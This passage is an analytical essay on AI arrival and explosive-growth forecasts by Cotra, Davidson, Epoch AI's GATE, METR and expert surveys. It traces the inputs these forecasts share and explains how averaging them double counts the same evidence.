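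The figure for the brain comes from Joseph Carlsmith, one of Davidson's colleagues at Open Philanthropy, and Cotra's report draws on the same work. This version of the conditional claim therefore shares an input with the biological anchors, even though it looks like pure economics. If the brain performs ten times as many operations as estimated, an AI worker would cost $150,000, the economy would have to save its entire output to meet the condition, and Cotra's dates would be too early. That would weaken this version without refuting the conditional claim as a whole, because cheaper hardware could eventually make up the difference and the argument from accelerating research doesn't use the estimate.

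Most objections to the conditional claim concern what could hold growth back once the AI exists. Governments might restrict it, people might prefer to deal with other people, or a few essential tasks might be hard to automate and slow everything else down. Erdil and Besiroglu review nine such objections and find none decisive, though they warn against high confidence. They suggest that many of the objections lack numbers. For example, someone can say that land or energy will limit growth without showing that it would keep growth below 30% a year.

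A person could accept every step of this argument and still expect the necessary AI in 2030, in 2130 or never. Growth theory helps estimate how likely growth is to explode once suitable AI exists, but not how likely that AI is to arrive.

Writers often multiply these two chances and give only the result, which is easy to mistake for the conditional chance. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" by 2100 at about even. That figure includes a forecast of AI because it covers the automation as well as the growth. They also describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, but in his calculation 30% is the overall chance and the conditional chance is about 60%. A reader who took the 30% as conditional and multiplied it by, say, a 45% chance of AI would count the chance of AI twice and get 13.5%.

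### How Davidson reached 30%

In the main part of his growth report, Davidson writes that the date of advanced AI is "not a focus of this report" and refers readers to the survey, the biological anchors and his own prior. But he uses all three in an appendix to calculate the chance of explosive growth. He defines explosive growth as a period of more than ten years, starting before 2100, in which GWP per person grows by more than 30% a year.

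He first had to decide what kind of AI would be enough for explosive growth. He chose what he calls a virtual worker, AI that can do anything a top-quality human could do while working remotely. He thought such AI would probably lead quickly to the robots that would also be needed. Growth might take a few decades to build up, so he set a deadline of 2080 for the virtual worker. He then combined his sources as follows.

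| Source | Chance of a virtual worker by 2080 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 0.70 | 35 points |
| Expert survey | 45% | 0.15 | 6.75 points |
| Semi-informative prior | 15% | 0.15 | 2.25 points |
| Total | | 1.00 | 44% |

Two of these entries involve further judgement. Cotra's best guess for 2080 was about 70%, with a low estimate of 40% and a high one of 90%. Davidson used 50% because he gave less weight to the kinds of training in her model that need less compute, in which an AI system learns from short tasks, and because he suspected that human-level robotics might be needed too. The survey's 45% is the midpoint between about 60% for machines that can do every task and about 30% for machines that can take over every occupation. The gap between those two figures had made Karnofsky doubt the survey answers. Davidson averaged them, so any carelessness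 in the answers also affects his growth figure.

Next he asked whether such AI would tend to cause explosive growth. He put 80% on theories in which growth comes mainly from new ideas, and these imply that it would. He raised his estimate to 90% because some rival theories agree, then cut it back to 80% in case no existing theory works for an economy in which machines can replace workers entirely. He also allowed a 25% chance that some unforeseen bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, though he admits he had done very little research on that question. This gives a 60% chance (0.8 × 0.75) that such AI would cause explosive growth. He says he would have chosen about 75% if he had guessed the number directly.

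Finally, he put a 2% chance on explosive growth if the AI doesn't arrive in time, perhaps because of biotechnology or because people learn to run human minds on computers. This applies only to the remaining 56% of cases, so it adds about one percentage point. The whole calculation is

0.44 × 0.6 + 0.56 × 0.02 ≈ 0.275

which he rounds to 30%. He doesn't think the number is robust, and says that on a different day he might have given anything from 15% to 60%.

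About 96% of this probability depends on the arrival of AI. The calculation uses neither 2043 nor 2047. Long-run economic history is one of Davidson's reasons for favouring theories based on ideas, so it has some influence on what he expects AI to do, but not on when he expects AI to arrive.

If Davidson had used Cotra's best guess of 70% for the biological anchors instead of his own 50%, his estimated chance of explosive growth would have been 36%. Her low estimate would have given 23% and her high estimate 44%. Each ten-point change in the biological anchors estimate moves the growth figure by about four points, whereas a ten-point change in the survey or the prior moves it by a little under one. None of these changes affects Roodman's dates.

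The 30% is therefore not a fourth forecast of when AI will arrive. Anyone who knows the three forecasts and their weights can calculate the 44% without using any economics. Davidson then multiplied it by 0.6, which shouldn't change anyone's probability that AI will arrive but might reasonably change their view of what would follow. Cotra assumed that a model able to replace workers would speed up growth tenfold, whereas Davidson gave his own version of that step a 60% chance.

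Using Davidson's 30% to support Cotra's probabilities would also be somewhat circular, because her model is its largest input. His review of growth theory can help to test her probabilities, because he could have found that even very capable AI wouldn't cause explosive growth.

### Averaging the growth figure with its own inputs

Karnofsky's table avoided this problem by giving growth no probability. But a reader who finds the 30% elsewhere might well take a simple average of it and the other three forecasts, thinking that this gives each source a weight of 0.25.

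To find the weights that the sources would really have, let b, v and p be the chances of AI according to the biological anchors, the survey and the prior. Davidson's calculation can then be rewritten as

growth figure = 0.58 × (0.70b + 0.15v + 0.15p) + 0.02

The 0.58 is his 60% chance of explosive growth with AI minus his 2% chance without it. Putting this into the four-way average gives

average = 0.35b + 0.27v + 0.27p + 0.005

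The biological anchors enter the average twice, once directly and once through the growth figure, so their effective weight is about 0.35 rather than 0.25. If their probability is 20 points too high, the average will be 7 points too high, rather than the 5 a reader would expect. This assumes that an error in Cotra's model would change Davidson's adjusted version of her figure by the same amount, which is roughly right if the error concerns something they both accepted, such as the price of computing.

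The weight would be even higher if a reader converted the 30% from a probability about growth back into a probability of AI, Davidson's 44%. That makes all four numbers comparable, but it also removes the factor that was reducing the overlap. The biological anchors would then have a weight of 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.70, or about 0.43.

This kind of double counting can lower the combined forecast as well as raise it. With Cotra's 70%, the survey's 45% and Davidson's 15%, the average chance of AI by 2080 is 43%. Adding the unrounded growth figure of about 28% lowers the average to 39.5%. Much of the drop occurs because the growth figure is the chance that AI arrives and growth then explodes, which is bound to be lower than the chance that AI arrives. Adding it also makes the average more sensitive to a single model, and the result is no longer the probability of a single event.

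For a reader interested in growth, it is simpler to leave the growth figure out of the average and apply Davidson's conditional probabilities afterwards. A 43% chance of AI by 2080 then implies about a 27% chance of explosive growth by 2100. This method counts each forecast of AI once and uses the economics only for the question of growth, which it can help to answer.

### Models that forecast AI and growth together

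Some later forecasters have put the whole chain, from investment to AI to growth and back to investment, into one model. Epoch AI did this in *GATE* (2025), which it calls an integrated assessment model because it joins a technical process to a model of the economy. Investors pay for chips and research, which increase the supply of effective computing. This measure counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. More effective computing allows larger training runs, which automate more of the tasks that people do. Output then rises, and part of it goes back into chips and research.

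The most important number in the chain is the amount of effective compute needed to train AI that can do every task. *GATE* sets this to 10^36.5 operations by default, a figure Epoch AI took from Cotra's biological anchors. Users can vary it from 10^33 to 10^41, a range that also follows her distribution. The simulation starts with 10% of tasks already automated and a largest training run of about 5 × 10^25 operations. The automated share begins to rise when training runs reach about 10^30.5 operations. It then grows by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase, so AI can do 55% of tasks at 10^33.5 operations.

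An error in Cotra's estimate would therefore affect both results. If full automation takes a thousand times as much computing as estimated, AI arrives later in the model, and so does the growth it causes. The two dates would still agree, because they depend on the same estimate. Other inputs overlap as well. Epoch AI used Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power to work out how much computing an AI system needs to perform the hardest tasks. It also borrowed from Davidson's takeoff report the idea of a gap between the computing needed for automation to start to matter and the computing needed for full automation.

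In Davidson's appendix, AI affects growth but growth doesn't affect AI. In *GATE*, growth also affects AI, because a richer economy can afford more computing and therefore gets better AI sooner. A mistaken economic assumption can then change the forecast date of AI. If the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest of the economy more than Epoch AI assumed, output would grow more slowly at first, leaving less money for chips and delaying full automation. A forecaster therefore can't treat the AI date and the growth date from such a model as separate findings.

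Epoch AI's *GATE* leaves out the feedback loop between output and technology that drives Roodman's curve. It holds technology outside AI fixed, partly because letting it improve along with output would often send the economy towards infinity, which the method of solving the model can't easily handle. Growth in *GATE* is fast because the number of AI workers rises and they can do a widening range of tasks. Roodman's model and *GATE* are both about economic growth but have almost no inputs in common, whereas *GATE* and the biological anchors share their most important input. Sorting forecasts by subject would therefore wrongly group *GATE* with Roodman's model instead of with the biological anchors.

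Epoch AI, which built GATE, has limited trust in the model's dates. Its *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the default settings predict growth of 23% in 2027, and calls this far too aggressive to be plausible. Assuming much tighter bottlenecks between tasks typically didn't prevent a huge acceleration in the first five years. One likely reason is an assumption described in Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*. The model lets AI without a body replace human labour perfectly in every task, although in practice AI would often need robots or other equipment. The model also has no limit on training data and assumes that a single planner makes the best possible investments for everyone. In the documentation, Epoch AI recommends the model for studying general patterns and describes its numerical predictions as much less reliable.

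A single model makes overlap easier to find. Davidson's weights are in an appendix and a footnote, but *GATE* comes with a list of its inputs and their sources, and users can change an input and see the dates for AI and growth move together. A forecast made with the default settings should count as another version of the biological anchors. If a user has replaced Cotra's training requirement with a different estimate, an auditor needs to find out where that estimate came from.

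## Computing assumptions shared by the biological anchors and semi-informative priors reports

One version of Davidson's semi-informative prior counts growth in computing, and he took most of the figures for it from a draft of Cotra's biological anchors report. His central estimate averages this version with two others. Davidson's and Cotra's forecasts would otherwise appear to have the least in common of any pair among the four, because he designed his prior to leave out nearly everything people have learned about AI since 1956, while she built the biological anchors from that kind of knowledge. How much the shared figures matter depends on how each calculation uses them.

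### How Cotra gets from a brain to a date

The hardest part of Cotra's model is estimating how much computing it takes to train a transformative model. For the comparisons that carry most of the weight, Cotra uses the formula

training computing = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs for each second of human-speed thought, about 10^16. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Existing networks perform between 1 and 100 operations per parameter for each input, and Cotra thought that a model working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. Combined with F, these ranges imply between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain. K and α determine how many training examples a network of that size needs, and her central values give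 about 10^13 examples.

H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. That might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a research project. Training takes 10^16 × 10^3 × 10^13 = 10^32 operations with a horizon of 1,000 seconds, and 10^35 with a horizon of a million seconds (about twelve days). Cotra found every value from one second to several years plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

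The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's guide to the model.

| Comparison | Median operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized neural network with a short, medium or long horizon | 10^32, 3 × 10^34 or 10^37 | 65% in total |
| Model as fast as the brain, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
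| All of the above are much too low | | 10% |

The extreme comparisons, which attracted a lot of criticism, have roughly offsetting effects on the model's forecast dates. Astral Codex Ten reports that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change those dates.

These requirements are for the algorithms of 2020, so Cotra then projected three trends. Better algorithms halve the computing needed every two to three years. The price of computing halves every two and a half years, until it has fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a cap. Together, these trends increase effective computing, which counts better algorithms as extra hardware, by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Astral Codex Ten puts the gap to be closed at roughly twelve orders of magnitude (factors of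 ten). At that rate, closing it takes about 30 years from 2020, close to Cotra's median of 2052.

### The growth rate inside the spending cap

Cotra's model depends on ordinary economic growth through its cap on spending. Judging by projects such as the Manhattan Project, she assumed that a developer could spend at most 1% of the largest country's GDP on a training run. She also assumed that this GDP would grow by about 3% a year.

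Taken literally, that assumption conflicts with the growth extrapolation. Roodman's curve puts growth at about 7% already and has it rising towards infinity in the 2040s. Averaging his date with Cotra's therefore combines results that rest on incompatible assumptions about the economy of the 2030s.

The conflict doesn't affect Cotra's dates much. If spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, it reaches the cap of 1% of American GDP in about 2042, and the growth rate of GDP makes no difference until then. If GDP then grew explosively, by 30% a year instead of 3%, the cap would rise much faster. A developer could afford in about 2049 what Cotra's assumptions allow in 2052, which would bring her median forward by only about three years.

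The two can also be reconciled. If AI is what causes explosive growth, we should expect fairly normal growth until AI arrives, as Cotra assumed. Recent growth of about 3.65% a year is also closer to her figure than to Roodman's. But on this reading, we can no longer use the curve to forecast when growth will take off.

Growth enters the biological anchors report through a single number, which is based on recent experience and has little effect on the median. This supports treating the two forecasts as separate.

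### How the semi-informative prior turns failures into a probability

Davidson began with a rule that Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. If something has failed n times and never succeeded, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it will succeed on the next try, as if we had also seen one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. By 2020, AI researchers had been trying for 64 years, so their chance of success would be 1 in 66 in the next year and 20% by 2036.

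The rule gives implausibly high probabilities at the start, when n is zero. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that, under the rule, the founders of the field in 1956 should have expected a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

Davidson replaced that 50% with a first-trial probability of his own choosing. If we write it as 1/X, the chance of success at some point in the next m trials, after n failures, is

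m / (X + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule sets X to 2, which gives 16/81, or 20%. Davidson prefers an X of 300, which gives 16/379, or 4%. He also varied how quickly failures lower the estimate and when to start counting them, but neither choice changes the result much when the trials are years and the starting probability is this low.

Davidson's second version treats each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, rather than each year, as a trial. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, and he took 4.3% as typical growth for a research field, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. That makes 160 failed trials so far and 40 more by 2036, which gives a probability of 40/(300 + 160 + 39), or 8%.

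The third version counts each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run. Davidson imagined the field starting in 1956 with one dollar's worth of computing. That amount had doubled about 59 times by 2020, when OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train and the price per operation was vastly lower. It would double another 11 times by 2036 if the largest run then cost $100 million, or 21 times if it cost $100 billion.

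To turn doublings of computing into a probability, Davidson estimated that doubling all the research done so far is equivalent to about five doublings of computing. On that basis, computing growth up to 2020 counts as about 190 ordinary years of failure, and growth from 2020 to 2036 counts as roughly 35 to 70 more. The formula then gives 7% for the cheaper case and 12% for the more expensive one, within a percentage point of Davidson's own results. He averaged this method with three others, two of them based on biological comparisons, which raised the estimate to 15%.

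| What counts as a trial | Central estimate for AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 8% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training run | 15% |
| Davidson's overall estimate | 8% |

The three versions average 9%, or about 8% after Davidson tried other settings and lowered the computing figure to 13%. His final model also gives about 8%. It includes some probability that AGI is impossible, and it gives less weight to versions in which AGI was likely by 2020.

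The two versions that don't use computing average 6%. A reader worried about overlap with Cotra can use that figure. Davidson's low-end case similarly gives computing no weight.

The figure for 2100 depends even less on computing. Using calendar years alone, the formula gives 80/443, or 18%. Allowing for a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible lowers this to about 16%. Davidson's published figure, which Karnofsky put in his table, is 20%.

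### Which numbers Davidson took from Cotra

The research papers, the starting probability and the 64 years of failure owe nothing to the biological anchors. The computing version is another matter.

| Input to the computing version | Where Davidson got it |
|---|---|
| Price of computing fell by 11 orders of magnitude from 1956 to 2020 | Data in Cotra's draft |
| Price will fall by another 2 orders of magnitude by 2036 | Cotra's projections |
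| Largest training run might cost $100 billion by 2036 | High end of Cotra's forecast |
| Evolution used 10^41 operations | Cotra's estimate |
| The brain performs 10^15 operations a second | Carlsmith's report, which Cotra also used |
| One doubling of research is worth about five of computing | An OpenAI study, which Cotra also used |
| First-trial probability of 1 in 300 for a calendar year | Davidson's comparisons with other technologies |

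The two reports share many inputs, but an error in any one of them seems to have only a small effect on Davidson's overall estimate. If Cotra was too optimistic about prices, and computing gets only ten times cheaper by 2036 instead of a hundred times, the estimates for the two spending cases drop from 7% and 12% to about 5% and 11%. If the other methods fell by a similar amount, Davidson's overall estimate would fall by less than one percentage point.

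The evolution figure makes even less difference. In the method that uses it, Davidson starts counting at 10^21 operations, roughly enough to run and debug a brain-sized system for two weeks. He puts the chance of success at 50% by the time a training run uses as much computing as evolution did, 20 orders of magnitude above that starting point. GPT-3 had covered about 2.5 of those, and the $100 million case adds 3.3, so the chance by 2036 is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. If evolution used ten thousand times as many operations, the chance falls to 11%. In Cotra's model, raising every requirement ten-thousandfold would delay the median by roughly sixteen years, because by the 2050s spending would be growing only as fast as GDP.

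The semi-informative prior is insensitive to computing assumptions because it spreads the chance of success over a wide range of possible levels of effort. An extra order of magnitude of computing is a small step across that range, whichever report the number came from. The two reports do share these assumptions, but the assumptions have little effect on the prior and can't explain why the two forecasts differ so much by 2100.

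### Growth history in the starting probability

Davidson chose 1 in 300 by looking at several groups of comparable cases, and economic history might have influenced that choice. The group he found most relevant was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years. He corrected for having picked successes, and his cautious estimate from this group was 1 in 300. Researchers solve about 1 in 170 unsolved mathematical conjectures each year, but he considered this group the least informative.

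Another group consists of technologies that transformed work and society. Davidson assumed there had been two such transformations and spread the chance of another across history in proportion to technological progress. Since AGI is less likely than a transformation of any kind, he concluded that its first-trial probability should be below 1 in 130. The natural candidates for the two transformations are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which also stand out most in the long-run growth record.

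That would be a link to growth history, but it has almost no influence on the result, because the argument only sets an upper limit and Davidson's preferred value of 1 in 300 is already well below it. Someone who rejected the comparison could still keep that value based on the other arguments. Davidson called all these arguments fairly weak and said that people could reasonably differ from him by a factor of three or more.

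The semi-informative priors report also uses growth data to test what would happen if people had been trying to automate their work since 5000 BCE. Treating each ancient year like a modern one would add thousands of failures, so the report weights years by how fast the world was changing. Weighting by growth in GWP gives 220 trials before 1956 and lowers the 2036 estimate from 4.2% to 2.7%. Weighting by population or by French income per person gives nearly the same answer. This modest reduction comes from a check on the prior and does not affect the report's central estimate, the number most people quote, because that estimate starts in 1956 or later.

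### One study of image recognition, used in opposite directions

Both forecasters relied on the OpenAI study in the table for a judgement about algorithms. In it, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computing it took to match the 2012 performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. By 2019, the best algorithms needed 44 times less computing, which is a halving about every 16 months. The comparison used six models.

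Cotra took this as her main evidence on algorithmic progress but assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years. Her reason was that researchers could aim directly at a narrow test like this one, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on training a transformative model. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, she said she had done "very little research" on the subject and expected many readers to change the figure.

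Davidson used the same result to set his exchange rate between research and computing. A 44-fold improvement is about 5.5 doublings, and the total amount of AI research had roughly doubled over the same seven years. So he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computing, and rounded this to five in his tables.

Later work suggested that algorithms for the most advanced AI systems improve about threefold a year. Correcting for this makes Cotra's date earlier, because a given amount of computing achieves more, but it makes Davidson's computing version less optimistic. Seven years at that pace doubles algorithmic efficiency about 11 times, so research looks more valuable relative to computing, and each doubling of computing counts for less. With an exchange rate of ten, his two spending cases fall from 7% and 13% to 4% and 8%.

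The odd result that faster progress lowers the probability of AGI shows a limit of this version of the prior, which counts only physical computing and gives no direct credit for better algorithms. It also shows that forecasts with a shared input don't always err in the same direction. An error in the common source pushes these two in opposite directions, so their average would be less wrong than if both had erred the same way.

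### The computing growth that both compute models underestimated

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) builds on the biological anchors report and also uses effective computing as its basic unit, so the two forecasts err together. Davidson added two feedback loops, in which investors spend more as AI becomes more useful, and AI systems take over some of the research that improves chips and algorithms. He estimated that training AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective computing as training AI that can do a fifth of cognitive tasks, so the loops have time to operate before AGI arrives.

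According to Astral Codex Ten, these additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Both models assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the rate turned out to be about 200%. A reader in 2023 who took the later model as rough confirmation that Cotra's forecast was about right, perhaps slightly late, would have been relying on the same mistaken assumption.

Astral Codex Ten says Cotra and Davidson expected effective computing to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it has grown by 10.7, with a factor of 3.6 from more physical computing and 3.0 from better algorithms. The comparison relies on a 2025 review of Davidson's model by John Crox, who used newer data from Epoch AI. Crox puts the growth assumed in Davidson's model at about 2.5 times a year and actual growth at about 12. Cotra's long-run trends also multiply to about 2.5, so the forecast figure of 3.6 may understate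 the forecasters' error, though she expected a faster build-up before 2025.

The gap between these rates compounds, so covering twelve orders of magnitude takes about 30 years at 2.5 times a year, 22 years at 3.6, and 12 years at 10.7. Algorithmic progress accounts for between half and three quarters of the shortfall, depending on whose figures we use. Most of the rest comes from companies spending more and training for longer than the forecasters assumed.

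Cotra's adjustment caused part of the mistake, but not most of it. If she had used the OpenAI study's rate unchanged, she would have assumed progress of about 70% a year, which was still far too slow. Astral Codex Ten explains that algorithms improve more slowly on an easy task, where researchers have already found the obvious savings, than at the limit of what AI can do. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019. Davidson's model derives its rate from growth in research effort and the returns to that effort, but the result is nearly the same as Cotra's.

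Crox changed two things in the takeoff model, and his review gives the effect of each on the date when AI could do all economic tasks. Astral Codex Ten says that running the model with the newer data gives AGI in 2030, which makes it sound as though one wrong input explains the whole delay.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in effective computing | late 2034 |
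| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

His figure of 2030 is the mean across more and less aggressive scenarios.

The lower training requirement follows from Crox's judgement that the AI of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and that training it had taken about 10^27 effective operations. In Davidson's model, automating 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more operations than automating 1%, so full automation should take about 2 × 10^32 operations, instead of the 10^36 Davidson had assumed. This is the more debatable change, as Crox says himself, because nobody can measure the 2.5% with any precision.

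But the training requirement is a shared input too. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a later forecasting project, describes Davidson's takeoff model as using Cotra's method to determine how much computing AGI needs. If Crox is right that Davidson's figure was thousands of times too high, Cotra's central requirement was probably too high as well. So the agreement between the 2020 and 2023 models was very weak evidence about how much computing AGI needs and how fast effective computing would grow, the two questions that mattered most. The feedback loops were new, but they couldn't correct either number.

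None of this affected the calendar version of the semi-informative prior, because it contains no estimate of algorithmic progress to correct. A model that ran three times as fast as expected would not change its forecast unless AGI arrived. The calendar version is therefore separate evidence, but it is separate because it leaves out information that turned out to be very important.

### METR's measure of results

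Many later forecasters have worked within Cotra's approach, and some have recommended doing so. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), her post announcing the model, argued that everyone should start from a variation on her model and adjust it, rather than average its date with one from growth trends. This may well produce better individual forecasts, but ten forecasters who followed the advice would all be using the same framework. A wide spread in their dates would not show that the forecasts were independent, because one method can give very different dates. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* traces the method back to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used the brain's computing power to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040.

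METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. This length is the system's time horizon. It differs from Cotra's effective horizon length, which concerns how long training must run before it gives useful feedback.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

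To get a date from this trend, we have to decide what horizon is long enough. Astral Codex Ten cites a guess by the AI Futures team that AI could start seriously improving itself at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months. If that means 120 to 500 hours of work, the trend reaches it between mid-2027 and early 2028. Astral Codex Ten warns that the guess may not correspond well to METR's scale. Improving AI research is also a different event from transforming the economy. But the calculation doesn't use estimates of the brain's computing power, chip prices or the rate of algorithmic progress.

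METR's trend therefore avoids the mistake that made the earlier dates too late. If algorithms improve faster than people think, METR will measure systems completing longer tasks, even if nobody has identified the cause. Likewise, if Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation turned out to be wrong by a factor of a hundred, Cotra's compute requirements would change but the measured time horizons would not.

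AI systems complete longer tasks largely because companies train them with more computing and better algorithms, and extending the trend in time horizons assumes that this will continue. If chips, electricity or investors' money ran short in 2027, effective computing would grow more slowly, and time horizons probably would too. Both forecasts would then be too early for the same reason. The dependence is weaker than between Cotra's model and Davidson's, where any error in one's estimates was also an error in the other's, but it is strongest for the question a forecaster most wants answered, whether recent progress will last.

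Newer versions of the old models also use METR's results. Crox relied partly on METR's tests of AI research skills to judge how many tasks current systems could do, and that judgement lowered the training requirement in Davidson's model. Astral Codex Ten uses METR's results to argue that the shortest horizons in Cotra's model are too short. These are sensible uses of new data, but METR's measurements helped produce both Crox's date of 2030 and the date from METR's trend, so the closeness of the two dates is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent.

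## Whether expert surveys add separate information

Surveys of AI researchers offer an alternative to forecasts based on brain estimates and chip prices. Researchers don't calculate their guesses with a formula, so a mistake in Cotra's training requirement can't affect them as directly as it affected Davidson's takeoff model. But researchers may base much of their guesses on the same progress in computing that the models project, and they may also have read the models.

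### The 2016 survey and the wording of its questions

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the average date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task was 2061, compared with 2138 for every occupation. They randomly assigned each person one of the two questions, so differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the 77-year gap.

A job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job, and the date given for jobs should be no later than the date given for tasks. Some respondents may have pictured businesses replacing their staff, although the occupations question was about when such machines could be built. This misreading is easy to make, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also describes the question as requiring economic deployment.

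The same researchers didn't expect the economy to change as soon as machines could do every task. Their median answers gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of that point, and an 80% chance within thirty years. Only 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was more likely right than wrong. By the researchers' median answers, Cotra's event could come decades after the one in the survey's main question.

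The wording effect makes it hard to read much into the survey's agreement with other forecasts. In Karnofsky's table, the survey seems to support Cotra's mid-century forecast from biological anchors. If Grace and colleagues had asked the same respondents only about occupations, the survey's forecast would have differed from hers by eighty years, even though the respondents' knowledge was the same.

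### Newer surveys and panels

AI Impacts, the research project that Grace leads, has repeated the survey three times with almost identical questions. For the 2023 round, it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 replied (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

| Round | Replies | 50% chance of machines that do every task | 50% chance of machines able to do every occupation |
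|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The answers to the two questions were still 69 years apart in 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the 2024 round, summarizes the answers in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a panel that answers new questions every month. Its members include AI scientists, economists and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers April and May 2026, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a top professional on at least 90% of the desk work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than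 five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, expects it in 2047.

Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall expert estimate of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, although medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly. These figures are close to Karnofsky's reading of the 2016 survey, about 20% by 2036 and 50% by 2060, even though the panel answered after ten more years of rapid progress and its question used a definition that leaves out physical work.

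The wording of a survey question has also led to a misreading here. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of panelists would, at the end of 2030, describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. *Introducing LEAP*, published by the institute, first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the description after readers objected. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of panelists to call it rapid.

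In a much smaller study of the speed of AI progress, METR (2025) and the institute questioned eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experts gave a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters 8%, that AI would soon advance as far in two years as it had in the six years to 2024. With such small groups, inviting one or two different people could have changed either median.

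### How a survey can repeat the models

The 2016 respondents answered before the reports existed, but their answers could have influenced Cotra's report. She discusses the survey in it and knew the survey's result when she chose her weights. She had her own reasons for those weights, but a forecaster whose model gives a date near the experts' date has less reason to recheck it for mistakes.

Later respondents have had more opportunity to pick up the models' conclusions, and they have also seen the same news as the modellers. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. Cotra had moved her own median from 2050 to 2040 in August 2022. Publicly visible progress in language models could have caused both changes without anyone reading anyone else's forecast. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*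 reviews five groups of forecasters and reports that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years. These are not five separate confirmations if all five groups were reacting to the same few products.

Individual forecasters' dates also move together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks the published dates of several well-known forecasters. Only one moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If private insights caused the changes, we would expect more of them to cancel out.

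### What researchers may know that the models leave out

People who train AI systems know which experiments failed, which problems keep coming back and how the next model is performing, and companies publish little of this. Cotra's model has no term for an obstacle that only a few laboratories have run into. If a survey picks up such knowledge, the survey adds new evidence, even though its respondents also follow chip prices.

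Insiders' views of AI differ from the public's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared staff at the AI developer Anthropic with American adults. 91% of staff and 39% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

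Some of this gap probably reflects knowledge. Staff have more experience with the tools, and 59% of them say AI cuts the time a suitable task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of adults who use AI at work. But people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company, where they hear their colleagues' opinions every day and have a financial interest in success. Even if the staff are right because they have all tried the same unreleased model, their agreement reflects only one piece of private evidence.

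Karnofsky objects to relying only on AI researchers, because building a technology and forecasting its effects are different skills. He compares it to asking solar-energy or oil companies to forecast climate change. The evidence on accuracy so far supports him. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and subject experts did no better overall than superforecasters. The questions covered climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics as well as AI, so the result is only a rough guide to AI forecasts.

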